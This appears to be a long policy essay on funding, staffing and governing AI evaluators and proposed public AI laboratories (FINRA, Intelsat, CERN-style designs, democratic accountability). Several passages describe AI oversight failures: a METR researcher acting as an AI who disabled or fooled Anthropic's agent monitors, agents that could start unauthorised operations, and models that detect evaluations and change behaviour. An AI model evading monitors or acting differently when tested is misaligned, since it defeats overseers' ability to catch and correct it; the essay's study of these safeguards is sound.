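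Pay makes it hard for government institutes to recruit people who can do this work. In August 2026 METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). That is more than twice the £145,000 ceiling for most AISI staff. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said the organisation could raise enough money but couldn't find enough people. Higher pay would help a government institute compete with METR and the companies, but it wouldn't quickly increase the number of experts.

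Barnes used to work at OpenAI, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. People also leave these bodies for the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in 2025 and joined Anthropic. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, later led AI safety at the US institute, and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Such moves don't prove bias, and a former employee may know exactly where a company hides its problems. The greater concern is a tester who hopes the company will hire them next year and could multiply their salary by staying on friendly terms with it.

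### The knowledge problem

An oversight body that designs its own tests relies less on a company's explanations, but good tests are expensive and wear out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe a model's score on a standard test, or benchmark, as:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here s is the score, q is the model's true quality, such as its ability or safety, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random noise, and B is how well the test separates the best current models. A company can inflate ξ by training on the test's questions or close copies of them. B falls as models improve, because a question that every model answers correctly no longer separates them. Keeping B high requires new questions near the limit of what models can do, which few experts can write.

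Esposito and Zhang also explain why a private test maker spends too little on this. Let V be the value of a good test to society, α the share of that value the test maker can collect as income, and C the cost of its investment I. The best investment for society maximises V − C, but the test maker maximises αV − C. If, for illustration, spending I million dollars creates a public value of 20√I million, the best amount for society is $100 million. A test maker that can collect half the value would stop at $25 million.

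A tester also needs to keep its questions secret, but if it sends them to a model on a company's servers, the company may be able to store them. Publishing the questions would make them useless for testing. The tester can instead publish how it chooses and scores them, so that outsiders can check its work.

Even the company may lack some knowledge about its models. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and argues that full access to weights and training records doesn't solve this. An oversight body therefore needs researchers who can devise new methods, as well as a right to documents.

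### Who should pay the overseer?

Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI. Donors, including AISI, fund METR. Most plans for a larger system rely on the AI companies' money, which is reasonable because the companies create the risks and can afford to pay for tests.

Who chooses the tester may matter as much as who pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities later collapsed. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expects a similar problem with AI auditors. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, published by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, quotes the group's warning that companies may choose superficial auditors over rigorous ones.

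An experiment on factory pollution offers good evidence on how companies influence the auditors they hire. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own environmental auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent technicians to repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their emissions. The experiment can't show which change mattered most because the researchers introduced them together. A chimney measurement is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI model is dangerous.

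The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers fund it, but public representatives outnumber industry representatives on its board. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI, and the White House was soon reviewing a related plan. Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States.

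The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose three authors include former officials, finds the regulator's basic form reasonable but objects to industry funding for writing safety standards. The authors would let companies pay for shared testing equipment instead. They also warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies and could become an unofficial branch of the intelligence services.

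FINRA collects fees from more than 3,000 firms, so it can anger one without endangering its budget. If five AI companies shared the cost of an oversight body equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget. Compulsory fees set by a formula would reduce the danger that the body avoids angering its funders, provided the companies could not bargain over the formula.

An AI version would also need a government supervisor, as FINRA does. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC reviewed the decision. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the officials who would supervise an AI body.

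Gadinis, a law professor, proposes an independent board to write requirements for frontier AI companies, with auditors to check that companies follow them. To avoid presidential control, the board would be modelled on the one that sets international accounting standards. The accounting profession set up a standards committee in 1973, which for decades was a kind of club. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, its members became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began drawing salaries from a foundation they did not control. Securities regulators later gained a veto over who sits on the accounting board but no say over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

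The accounting board's record under pressure is mixed. In October 2008, when the European Union threatened to write its own exemption, it changed a rule within days, without its usual public consultation, so that banks could avoid reporting some losses. An AI board would face the same threat, because its standards would have force only where governments or customers required them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies and assign an auditor to each job. This proposal comes closest to the Gujarat experiment because companies would no longer choose their auditors. But paying the fees would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out. The government would also oversee the auditors directly, and a president could use that power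 to favour lenient ones.

**The White House accord.** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before then. This is the quickest of the four arrangements to set up, but it lets each company choose its own auditor.

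| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator like FINRA | AI companies | The regulator | A few companies supply most of its income |
| Standards board | A separate foundation pays the board | Usually the company, as in accounting | Its standards need governments or customers to require them |
| Clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | Companies can stay out |
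| White House accord | Each company | Each company | A company can hire a lenient auditor |

Combining the clearinghouse's method of assigning auditors with compulsory fees would be the best protection against company influence. It would require a law, and whoever ran the clearinghouse could still influence the auditors.

### Keeping the expertise without the control

There is a strong case for close contact with companies. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says that deep access at four companies let METR limit its estimate of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

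In another project, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The project was also partly reassuring, because the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. An outsider using only the public version of Claude could not have learned either fact.

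An evaluator therefore has to work inside companies without depending on their permission to return. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature in November 2026 would partly achieve this. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the bill would give auditors advance access to models and the power to question companies. It would also require annual compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Illinois passed a weaker law in July, which measures companies against their own promises.

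Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets, but they shouldn't decide alone what to redact. A law could let an independent official read the full report in private and reject redactions that only prevent embarrassment, much as judges inspect disputed documents. It could also protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions through an agreed secure channel. OpenAI, for example, couldn't punish employees for their answers to METR, though it could still dismiss someone for leaking trade secrets elsewhere.

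Rules on staff careers should be less strict. A two-year ban on joining any AI company would remove a tester's reason to please a future employer, but it would discourage many of the few qualified people from becoming testers. An institute could instead keep staff from working on their recent employers' models, require them to disclose job talks immediately, and have a second team repeat its most important tests.

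Even a single round of tests could be hard to staff, and repeating them takes more people. If five companies each needed an evaluation every four months, evaluators would have to do 15 a year. If each took 11 weeks, as METR's study of one question at Anthropic did, the work would occupy more than three teams all year, not counting annual audits. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting a bill under which the government would do some of the checking until there are enough independent auditors.

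## How would the proposed public AI laboratories be governed?

Evaluators like METR depend on AI companies because the companies own the models. A public laboratory that trained its own frontier models would not need the companies' permission to study them. But it would cost far more than an evaluator, or than the proposed Commerce Department laboratory, which would mostly study models that companies had trained. Governments and armed forces would also have more reason to want to control it. Researchers have drawn up several plans for such a laboratory, which differ most in how they divide the votes.

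### A BBC for AI

Chatham House proposes a "British AI Corporation" modelled on the BBC. A charter would commit it to building AI that strengthens fairness, honesty and creativity across the UK. The government would provide about £250 million to start it, and would give it preferential access to public computing resources for as long as it kept to its mission. After the initial funding, its income would come mainly from people and organisations paying to use its products. It would also compete for government contracts that now go to private suppliers.

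The idea of funding an AI corporation with income from users comes from the BBC's early years. From 1922 the BBC received a cut from every radio set sold, so it had a reason to make programmes that people would buy a radio to hear. Income from users could give an AI corporation the same incentive and spare it from asking ministers for money. But the BBC's cut ended within a few years, which left it dependent on a licence fee that the government controlled.

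The proposal is much clearer about money than about control. It doesn't specify who would appoint the board, change the charter or decide whether to publish model weights. Appointments and the charter matter because ministers have influenced the BBC largely through them. Whoever judged whether the corporation was keeping to its mission could cut off its computing, and might have more power than its board. Government contracts would also give ministers influence as customers, the kind of influence the Pentagon tried to use against Anthropic.

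The seed money would last little more than two years if 300 people each cost $500,000 a year, roughly the top salary METR was offering in August 2026, and nothing was spent on computing. Chatham House expects it to pay hundreds of experts at market rates for several years. A corporation of this size could build public services on other developers' open-weight models, but it could not train a frontier model.

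### CERN for AI

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, proposes a much larger laboratory in *Building CERN for AI*. It would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, member governments and companies would fund it, and the founders would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada.

Each member country would send a political representative to the governing board, which would have the final say on strategy and safety rules. The laboratory's managers would run its daily work. Two boards of independent experts would report directly to the political representatives, so that the representatives would not have to rely on the managers for information. One would check that research served the laboratory's mission, and the other would advise on training and releasing larger models. Companies could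 give advice but would have no vote.

CFG deliberately chose politicians for the laboratory's board over scientists, industry leaders or EU officials. It argues that AI is becoming a geopolitical matter, so governments will try to influence the laboratory whoever sits on the board. In its view, giving governments seats openly is better than creating "a politically neutral face" that lets them influence the laboratory covertly.

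Giving ministers open seats has some merit, because voters can hold a minister responsible for a recorded vote but never hear about a phone call to a supposedly neutral professor. Germany's broadcasting councils show how hidden influence can work, since parties found allies among members who officially represented churches or charities. But a minister with an open seat can still lobby other members privately. The German system also worked best where independent experts limited politicians' control over funding.

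CFG accepts part of this objection and would limit politicians to high-stakes strategic decisions. It cites the European Space Agency, where a council of governments sets strategy and a director general runs operations. That division would be harder to maintain in an AI laboratory, because whether to release a powerful model is both a routine technical decision and a major political one.

CFG also warns that governments with influence over funding would favour projects that helped their own industries. The European Space Agency has this problem by design, because it places contracts in member countries roughly in proportion to what they pay. CFG's main protections are the power to suspend or expel a country and a requirement that strategic decisions win a supermajority among both the full membership and the founders. These rules would stop one government from redirecting the laboratory, but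 not a large group of governments that agreed on a military use.

Companies could gain influence without votes by funding particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property. A drug company, for example, might steer research towards its own products. CFG would limit this influence by reserving at least a quarter of computing and staff spending for basic research into reliable AI.

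The treatment of model weights would depend on how dangerous a model was:

- The laboratory would publish the weights of its safer models.
- It would license riskier models to approved companies, which would receive the weights and help to pay for research.
- It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell access to them.

The third option could earn more than the research cost. It would also give the laboratory a commercial reason to keep its best models closed.

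CFG's preferred legal form is an EU joint undertaking, because its governance is flexible, it can take both public and private money, and it is quick to set up. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs European supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. But a joint undertaking's legal basis is also easier to change than CERN's. The EU's Council of ministers creates a joint undertaking by regulation, and a qualified majority of EU governments can amend that regulation if the European Commission proposes it. The UK, Switzerland and Canada would have no vote in the Council. Changing CERN's Convention requires the agreement of all its member states.

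### How Intelsat shared power

Another group of plans starts from Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recounts Intelsat's history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a satellite system with other countries. The Kennedy administration wanted a quick success in the space race and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed an interim agreement. Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technology. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to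 build it.

Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the network. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% from its partners. On some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

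In 1964 the United States promised to renegotiate Intelsat's interim terms, largely as a concession to the Europeans, in return for a quick agreement on favourable terms. It expected its technical lead to shrink, so it tried to make the interim terms last as long as possible. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, and COMSAT gradually lost management of the system.

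Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. Because Intelsat's rules barred it from charging countries different prices, competition in rich countries also lowered prices in poor ones, where they would otherwise have been much higher. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to win allies this way, and rich members stopped supporting the arrangement and turned Intelsat into a private company in 2001. Its public purpose had depended on the continued interest of its richest members, even though no single government had captured it.

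### An AI version with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are important to the supply of advanced chips. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

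The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI but would own the resulting models. Countries and companies would buy shares, and only countries could vote.

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders | 15% |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves | 10% |
| Other countries and companies, which buy in stages | 23% |

The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

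The first of these tests may be weaker than it looks. Before anyone has bought the last 23%, the United States holds 52 of the 77 issued shares, or 67.5%. If companies bought all of that 23%, it would still have 67.5% of the votes, because their shares carry none. In either case, unless the treaty counted votes differently, the United States would pass the two-thirds test by itself. The real limit on its power would be the need for five other founders to agree.

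The plan also includes physical protections in case the United States tries to take over the project. Half the computing would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them so that six of the nine founders had to agree to unlock them.

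Cryptographers already have a way to divide a key like this. A computer hides the key k in a random curve and gives each founder one point on it:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Six points are enough to work out the curve and therefore the key, k. Every possible key fits five points equally well, so five points give no information about k (the calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number).

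Ordinary chips have to decrypt the model's weights to run it, so an agency that controlled the building might be able to copy them while the model was in use. Specialised hardware can make copying harder, but the safeguard is still weakest when the model is running. The Atomic Energy Commission's practice of keeping nuclear cores separate had a similar limit, since it protected a bomb only until someone assembled it.

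Forethought's draft would replace the interim arrangements within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 at the latest. This copies Intelsat, but in 1964 the United States expected to become less dominant, whereas a country that controlled the first AGI might expect to become more dominant. Forethought's 2025 paper acknowledges that the United States would in that case be less willing to trade away later influence.

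Some researchers propose a partnership without an American majority. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025) argue that "AI bridge powers", capable countries other than the United States and China, could feasibly build frontier models together. No member would dominate the votes, but the partners would still need chips that American companies design and American export controls cover.

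### A joint laboratory with a legal monopoly

In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, suggests a treaty that could sort AI systems into four levels by risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and higher-risk ones would need a licence. Only an international joint laboratory could develop or run very high-risk systems. Nobody could build systems that posed an extreme risk to humanity until there were sufficient safety measures. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) develop the laboratory idea in a separate CIGI article.

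A legal monopoly would remove the pressure to release models before competitors do. It would also make capture far more serious, because nobody outside the laboratory could lawfully build an alternative. The power to assign models to risk levels would be almost as valuable as control of the laboratory. If the laboratory held that power, it could extend its monopoly by classifying more systems as very high-risk, so a separate oversight body should classify them instead.

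### Keep the companies and spread the shares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that governments need a new laboratory. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes leaving development to one or more companies and encouraging people, funds and governments around the world to buy their shares. Host governments would still regulate the companies.

The aim is to deter the government from seizing the company. Influential Americans who owned shares would have a reason to object if their government took the company over or taxed it punitively, because they would lose money. Foreign governments would have less reason to sabotage a project they partly owned. The company could also place some data centres abroad, where they would be harder for its home government to seize. Those in the United States could depend on regular coded messages from several foreign countries.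 If the machines ran only while at least N of M countries kept sending messages, M − N + 1 countries would have to stop sending to shut them down. With nine countries and N set at four, six would have to stop.

Bostrom argues that shareholder ownership would be fairer to the world than an American state project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (complete equality) to 1. If a fraction p of people own everything in equal shares and the rest own nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans make up 4.2% of humanity, so a project they all owned equally would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that share ownership worldwide is slightly less unequal, at 0.90–0.92.

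That comparison covers money better than control. In Bostrom's illustration, shares come in three classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and key parties such as founders could hold the third. If 90% of shares are in the first class, 9% in the second and 1% in the third, the owners of that 1% have 85% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes and profits to be widely spread, but Anthropic's founders kept a voting majority when the company went public.

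Wide shareholding would also do little against the milder measures governments actually use. Commerce stopped the release of two Anthropic models without taking any property. Investors who would resist nationalisation have the same financial reason to resist a safety rule that cuts profits, so wide shareholding does much more to protect a company from the state than to protect the public from that company.

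The four most detailed designs compare as follows.

| Design | Owner | Who votes | Who pays | Who holds the weights | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Corporation | The public | Unspecified | Government at first, then users | Unspecified | Its own income |
| CERN for AI | Member countries | Their political representatives | The EU, governments and companies | The laboratory, unless it publishes or licenses them | Supermajorities |
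| Intelsat for AGI | Countries and companies | Countries, by investment | The same investors | Founding countries, in encrypted parts | Founders' veto and shutdown switches |
| Open global investment | Shareholders | Shareholders, with unequal votes | Investors and customers | The company | Investors who would lose from seizure |

### Would a laboratory distract from a treaty?

Bostrom's practical objections to a CERN for AI are that it would need enormous public funding, take years to negotiate and struggle to keep secrets with staff from many countries. He adds that it wouldn't make companies or rival governments stop their own projects. CFG proposes to save time by using the joint undertaking, and to protect secrets by keeping sensitive work at a secure central site with few outside partners. These measures don't address the objection about competing projects.

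Some campaigners for an AI treaty go further and call the idea a distraction. They think AI safety needs enforcement and political will more than it needs research, and that a new European laboratory would probably trail the leading companies and leave them free to take the same risks. They think merging all the companies into one project and pausing the race would help, but is unlikely to happen. They want governments to agree first on what no developer may do, then create inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments followed a similar order to protect the ozone layer, agreeing on a general convention in 1985 and specific limits on chemicals two years later.

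Governments could also sign a treaty that doesn't create a laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications available.

One reply is that a group of European countries can found a laboratory without anyone else's permission, whereas a treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China. A laboratory could also train the experts that a future inspectorate would need. These are reasonable arguments for a laboratory, but they don't show that it would reduce the risk from models built elsewhere.

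The objection has less force against CIGI's and Forethought's plans, because both combine a laboratory with limits on everyone else. Under Forethought's draft, members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's approval. Someone would have to check compliance, so neither laboratory would work without treaty verification.

Another drawback of Forethought's plan is that it would bring AGI sooner, because it would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts this in exchange for a lead large enough to let the project slow down at dangerous moments. This trade-off makes sense only if the members would use the lead to slow down, and the country with 52% of the votes could block any decision to do so.

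### What Europe has started

European governments have taken up the idea of a shared laboratory, but on a far smaller scale than CFG proposed. In late 2025, France, Germany and the European Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative, a non-profit with public and private backers, and planned to launch it in early 2026. CFG welcomed it and urged the founders to include both technical and political members on its board and to avoid requiring consensus.

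Its apparent successor, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), was announced on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026) names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the founders, together with the Commission. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The initial funding is about a thirtieth of what CFG thought necessary for three years.

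Private backers have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). If that is part of the initial €1 billion, companies and other private backers are supplying most of the money. Non-profit status stops them from taking dividends, but they could still ask for board seats, early access to results or a say in what the laboratory studies. CFG's rule that companies may advise but not vote would be harder to apply to backers the budget depends on.

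The original initiative also planned to hand over successful projects once "private capital can take over". The founders would need to decide in advance who chooses the buyer and what the public gets in return. Otherwise the laboratory could stay independent while companies took control of its most valuable work.

In July 2026 the EU invited bids for seven "gigafactories", large data centres for training AI, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). CFG expects a European frontier laboratory to use them. If it does, their operators will become another group that can pressure it, unless a contract or law guarantees the laboratory's access.

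## Who controls an independent body that goes wrong?

A public AI laboratory with the strongest legal protection might have trustees who choose their own successors, an endowment, immunity from searches and a founding treaty that no single government can change. If its director used a frontier model to spy on critics, sold early access to friends or tilted the model's answers towards one party, the same protections would shield the director from elected governments that wanted to intervene. A power to remove the director for cause would help only if someone outside the laboratory discovered the misconduct and could prove it. Howard Hughes was the sole trustee of the medical institute he founded, and it got a proper board only after he died.

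### The democratic case for political control

The case against insulation applies even if the director is honest. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites two philosophers on this point. David Estlund calls it a fallacy to think that superior knowledge gives an expert the right to be the boss. Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives. On that view, a laboratory that could read everyone's messages would threaten freedom even if it never read them.

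Accountability was also central to *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court let presidents dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The majority quoted James Madison's 1789 argument for a "chain of dependence", in which junior officials depend on senior ones, senior officials on the president, and the president on the public. A law that protects a commissioner from dismissal breaks this chain. Voters who dislike the commissioner's decisions can't remove the commissioner, and the president can truthfully deny responsibility. The majority also doubted that such laws make officials independent, because officials freed from the president's control often become more subservient to Congress.

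This is a strong argument against an unelected body that can ban models or fine developers. But voters choose a president every four years on many issues at once, and they can't punish a decision they never hear about. For a testing institute, presidential control could reduce accountability, because a president who can dismiss the director for an honest report can keep voters from learning facts they need to judge the president. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing".

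Gorsuch also described a ratchet that makes power easier for Congress to give away than to take back. Congress can give an agency power by a simple majority if the president agrees. A later president who benefits from that power can veto an attempt to take it back, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A legislature that creates a powerful AI body therefore needs to put a way to take back the body's powers in the founding law.

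### Tucker's tests for delegation

In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposes tests for when a democracy may hand power to people whom voters can't remove. He argues that elections help a political system survive its failures, because people can blame the government of the day and vote it out. Since they can't vote out an independent agency, he argues, too much unelected power slowly erodes trust in the whole system.

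Expertise alone doesn't justify that risk. As Tucker points out in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. Insulating an institution from politics makes sense where the public wants a lasting policy and politicians would be tempted to abandon it, as with low inflation.

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints Tucker's seven conditions for delegating power. A delegation has to meet all of them after wide public debate. Tucker did not write them for AI, but they give fairly clear results when applied to building, releasing and testing frontier models.

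| Condition | Building | Releasing | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | No | Partly | Yes |
| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | No | No | Mostly |
| Politicians would struggle to keep to the policy | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The body makes no big choices about distribution, values or political power | No | No | Yes, if it only reports |
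| The legislature can oversee the body and the policy | Partly | Partly | Yes, if it can see the results |
| Public esteem can keep office-holders to the goal | Probably | Probably | Probably |

A goal is monitorable if outsiders can tell whether the body has met it. For example, a law could require a testing institute to measure how much each new model helps an untrained person to make a biological weapon, and to report within 30 days. "The public interest" is too vague to monitor. Tucker similarly criticizes the goals of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has to protect investors, keep markets orderly and help companies raise money. The law doesn't rank these goals, so a new chair can shift the emphasis between them without asking Congress. The economist Zingales, defending Tucker against a critic, warns that experts without a monitorable goal will lose legitimacy when they inevitably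 make mistakes.

The public's wish for caution is clearer than its views on what to build. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to make time for safeguards. These results are reasonable support for testing models, but they make a weaker case for a public laboratory that would train larger ones.

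Building and releasing a model also involve the choices about distribution and values that Tucker reserves for politicians. A laboratory has to decide whether hospitals or start-ups get scarce computing time, and how its model should answer questions about abortion. Whoever releases a model decides how much risk other people must bear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, but a public laboratory's trustees would be unelected too.

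Testing has the strongest case for independence from politicians because any government will promise honest tests but may later want to suppress a national champion's bad result. Release decisions have the same problem, but they also require a judgement about acceptable risk. A legislature could set the limit on risk in advance and let an independent body decide whether a particular model exceeds it.

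Elected politicians should keep control of the main priorities of a public laboratory that builds frontier models. This control matters most for a laboratory with a legal monopoly, like the one CIGI suggests, which would shift political power as well as computing. It matters less for a project like Apertus, because universities that publish a modest model have little power over anyone.

Few existing agencies would pass every test. Money and Banking finds that even the Fed falls short, because Congress gave it several goals without ranking them and its work on financial stability is hard to monitor. It still supports the Fed's independence and recommends clearer limits on its powers. An AI body that failed one test might likewise need a narrower task rather than a minister in charge.

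### How overseers check people who know more

Legislators oversee central bankers who know far more about monetary policy than they do. Rost describes three checks that make this possible:

- Transparency. The bank publishes minutes and holds press conferences, so outsiders can see its reasons.
- Answerability. The governor has to explain decisions to a committee of legislators, whose own economists can help them judge the answers.
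- Sanction. Politicians can appoint someone else when the governor's term ends.

None of this requires legislators to know what the interest rate should be, since they can judge the bank against its inflation target. Each check can also work when another fails. A bank that publishes little can still face hard questions, and a governor who evades them can still lose the job.

Rost argues that the three checks would fail together if the body in charge were vastly more capable than its overseers. The overseers couldn't evaluate its work well enough to follow its published reasons, judge its testimony or tell when it deserved a sanction.

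A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each check misses 20% of serious failures and the misses are unrelated. All three then miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose that in a share q of cases the overseers can't understand the evidence at all, so every check fails:

share missed = q + (1 − q) × 0.008

If q is 30%, the overseers miss about 31% of serious failures. A fourth check of the same kind would hardly help.

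Rost's example is a superintelligent AI that itself holds public authority. An institute run by people is a milder case, though its staff could come to rely on a model's advice that they can't check. There is also limited evidence that ordinary checks work independently of each other. Rost applies each of six standards to a different existing institution, for example accountability to central banks and legitimacy to a sentencing algorithm, so Rost doesn't show all six working independently in any one institution.

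Checking a result can also be much easier than producing it. If an institute reports that a model can break into a hospital's network, an outside engineer can repeat the attack on a copy of the network. Nobody can confirm that a model is harmless this way, because testers who find no dangers may have tried the wrong things. As the gap in capability grows, overseers will therefore probably lose the ability to check claims of safety well before they lose the ability to check warnings. Rost accepts part of this point and suggests limiting an AI's authority to areas where people can judge it by outcomes.

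Secrecy can make the checks fail together even without superintelligence. Tucker calls confidential bank supervision a "trust us" regime. Supervisors insisted they could not publish a bank's condition, so legislators could not judge the supervisors' work until a bank failed. A testing institute that showed its findings only to ministers and companies would put a parliament in the same position.

Overseers could narrow the gap with AI systems of their own, and Rost suggests having several systems check one another. Such checks would work only if the systems had different weaknesses. A parliament that used a laboratory's own model to check the laboratory would gain little.

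### Overriding the body or letting its powers expire

Tucker would let politicians override an independent agency only through a power written into its statute. Legislators who thought the agency was failing would have to say so publicly and explicitly, according to *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book in The American Interest. A compulsory delay before the override took effect would give experts and journalists time to respond.

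Waiting 60 days is harmless if a laboratory refuses to release a model, but could be disastrous if the laboratory is about to release a dangerous one. An order to halt a release could therefore take effect immediately and lapse unless the legislature confirmed it, while an order to release a model or give it to the armed forces would have to wait for a debate. Ministers should not be able to stop the laboratory from running tests or publishing findings, because they could use that power to suppress bad news.

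American law makes it harder for the legislature to override an independent body. Over 50 years, Congress had created nearly 300 legislative vetoes, which let it cancel executive decisions without passing a new law. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, so Congress must now pass a law to cancel a decision, with either the president's signature or enough votes to override the president's veto.

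An expiry date avoids that problem because the body loses its powers unless Congress renews them. But it also makes the body less independent, as the BBC's Charter reviews show. A founding law could limit this loss of independence by letting only exceptional powers expire, such as the power to demand unreleased models, while the institution and its budget continued.

A body can also go wrong by doing nothing. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) proposes giving an AI agency specific duties and firm deadlines. If the agency missed a deadline, a default rule set by Congress would take effect automatically, as happened under American hazardous waste law. Citizens could also sue to enforce the rules. These measures would be quicker than waiting for a new director, but they would leave the agency less discretion, and a default rule written two years earlier might no longer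 suit the technology.

### Published reasons and outside audits

Tucker wants a committee of equal members to make decisions, with one vote each. This prevents one person from dominating and shows the public where members disagree. But published votes can expose members to pressure, and published reasons can reveal how to misuse a model.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a compromise. Before each important decision, an organisation would record the evidence, who challenged the plan and who decided. A supervisor would read the full record and the public would get a summary. The organisation could keep details secret for a stated reason and period, but could not hide the record's existence. The supervisor would keep challengers' names confidential so junior staff could object safely. The paper treats the number of decisions that changed after a challenge as a better sign of control than the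 number of projects stopped.

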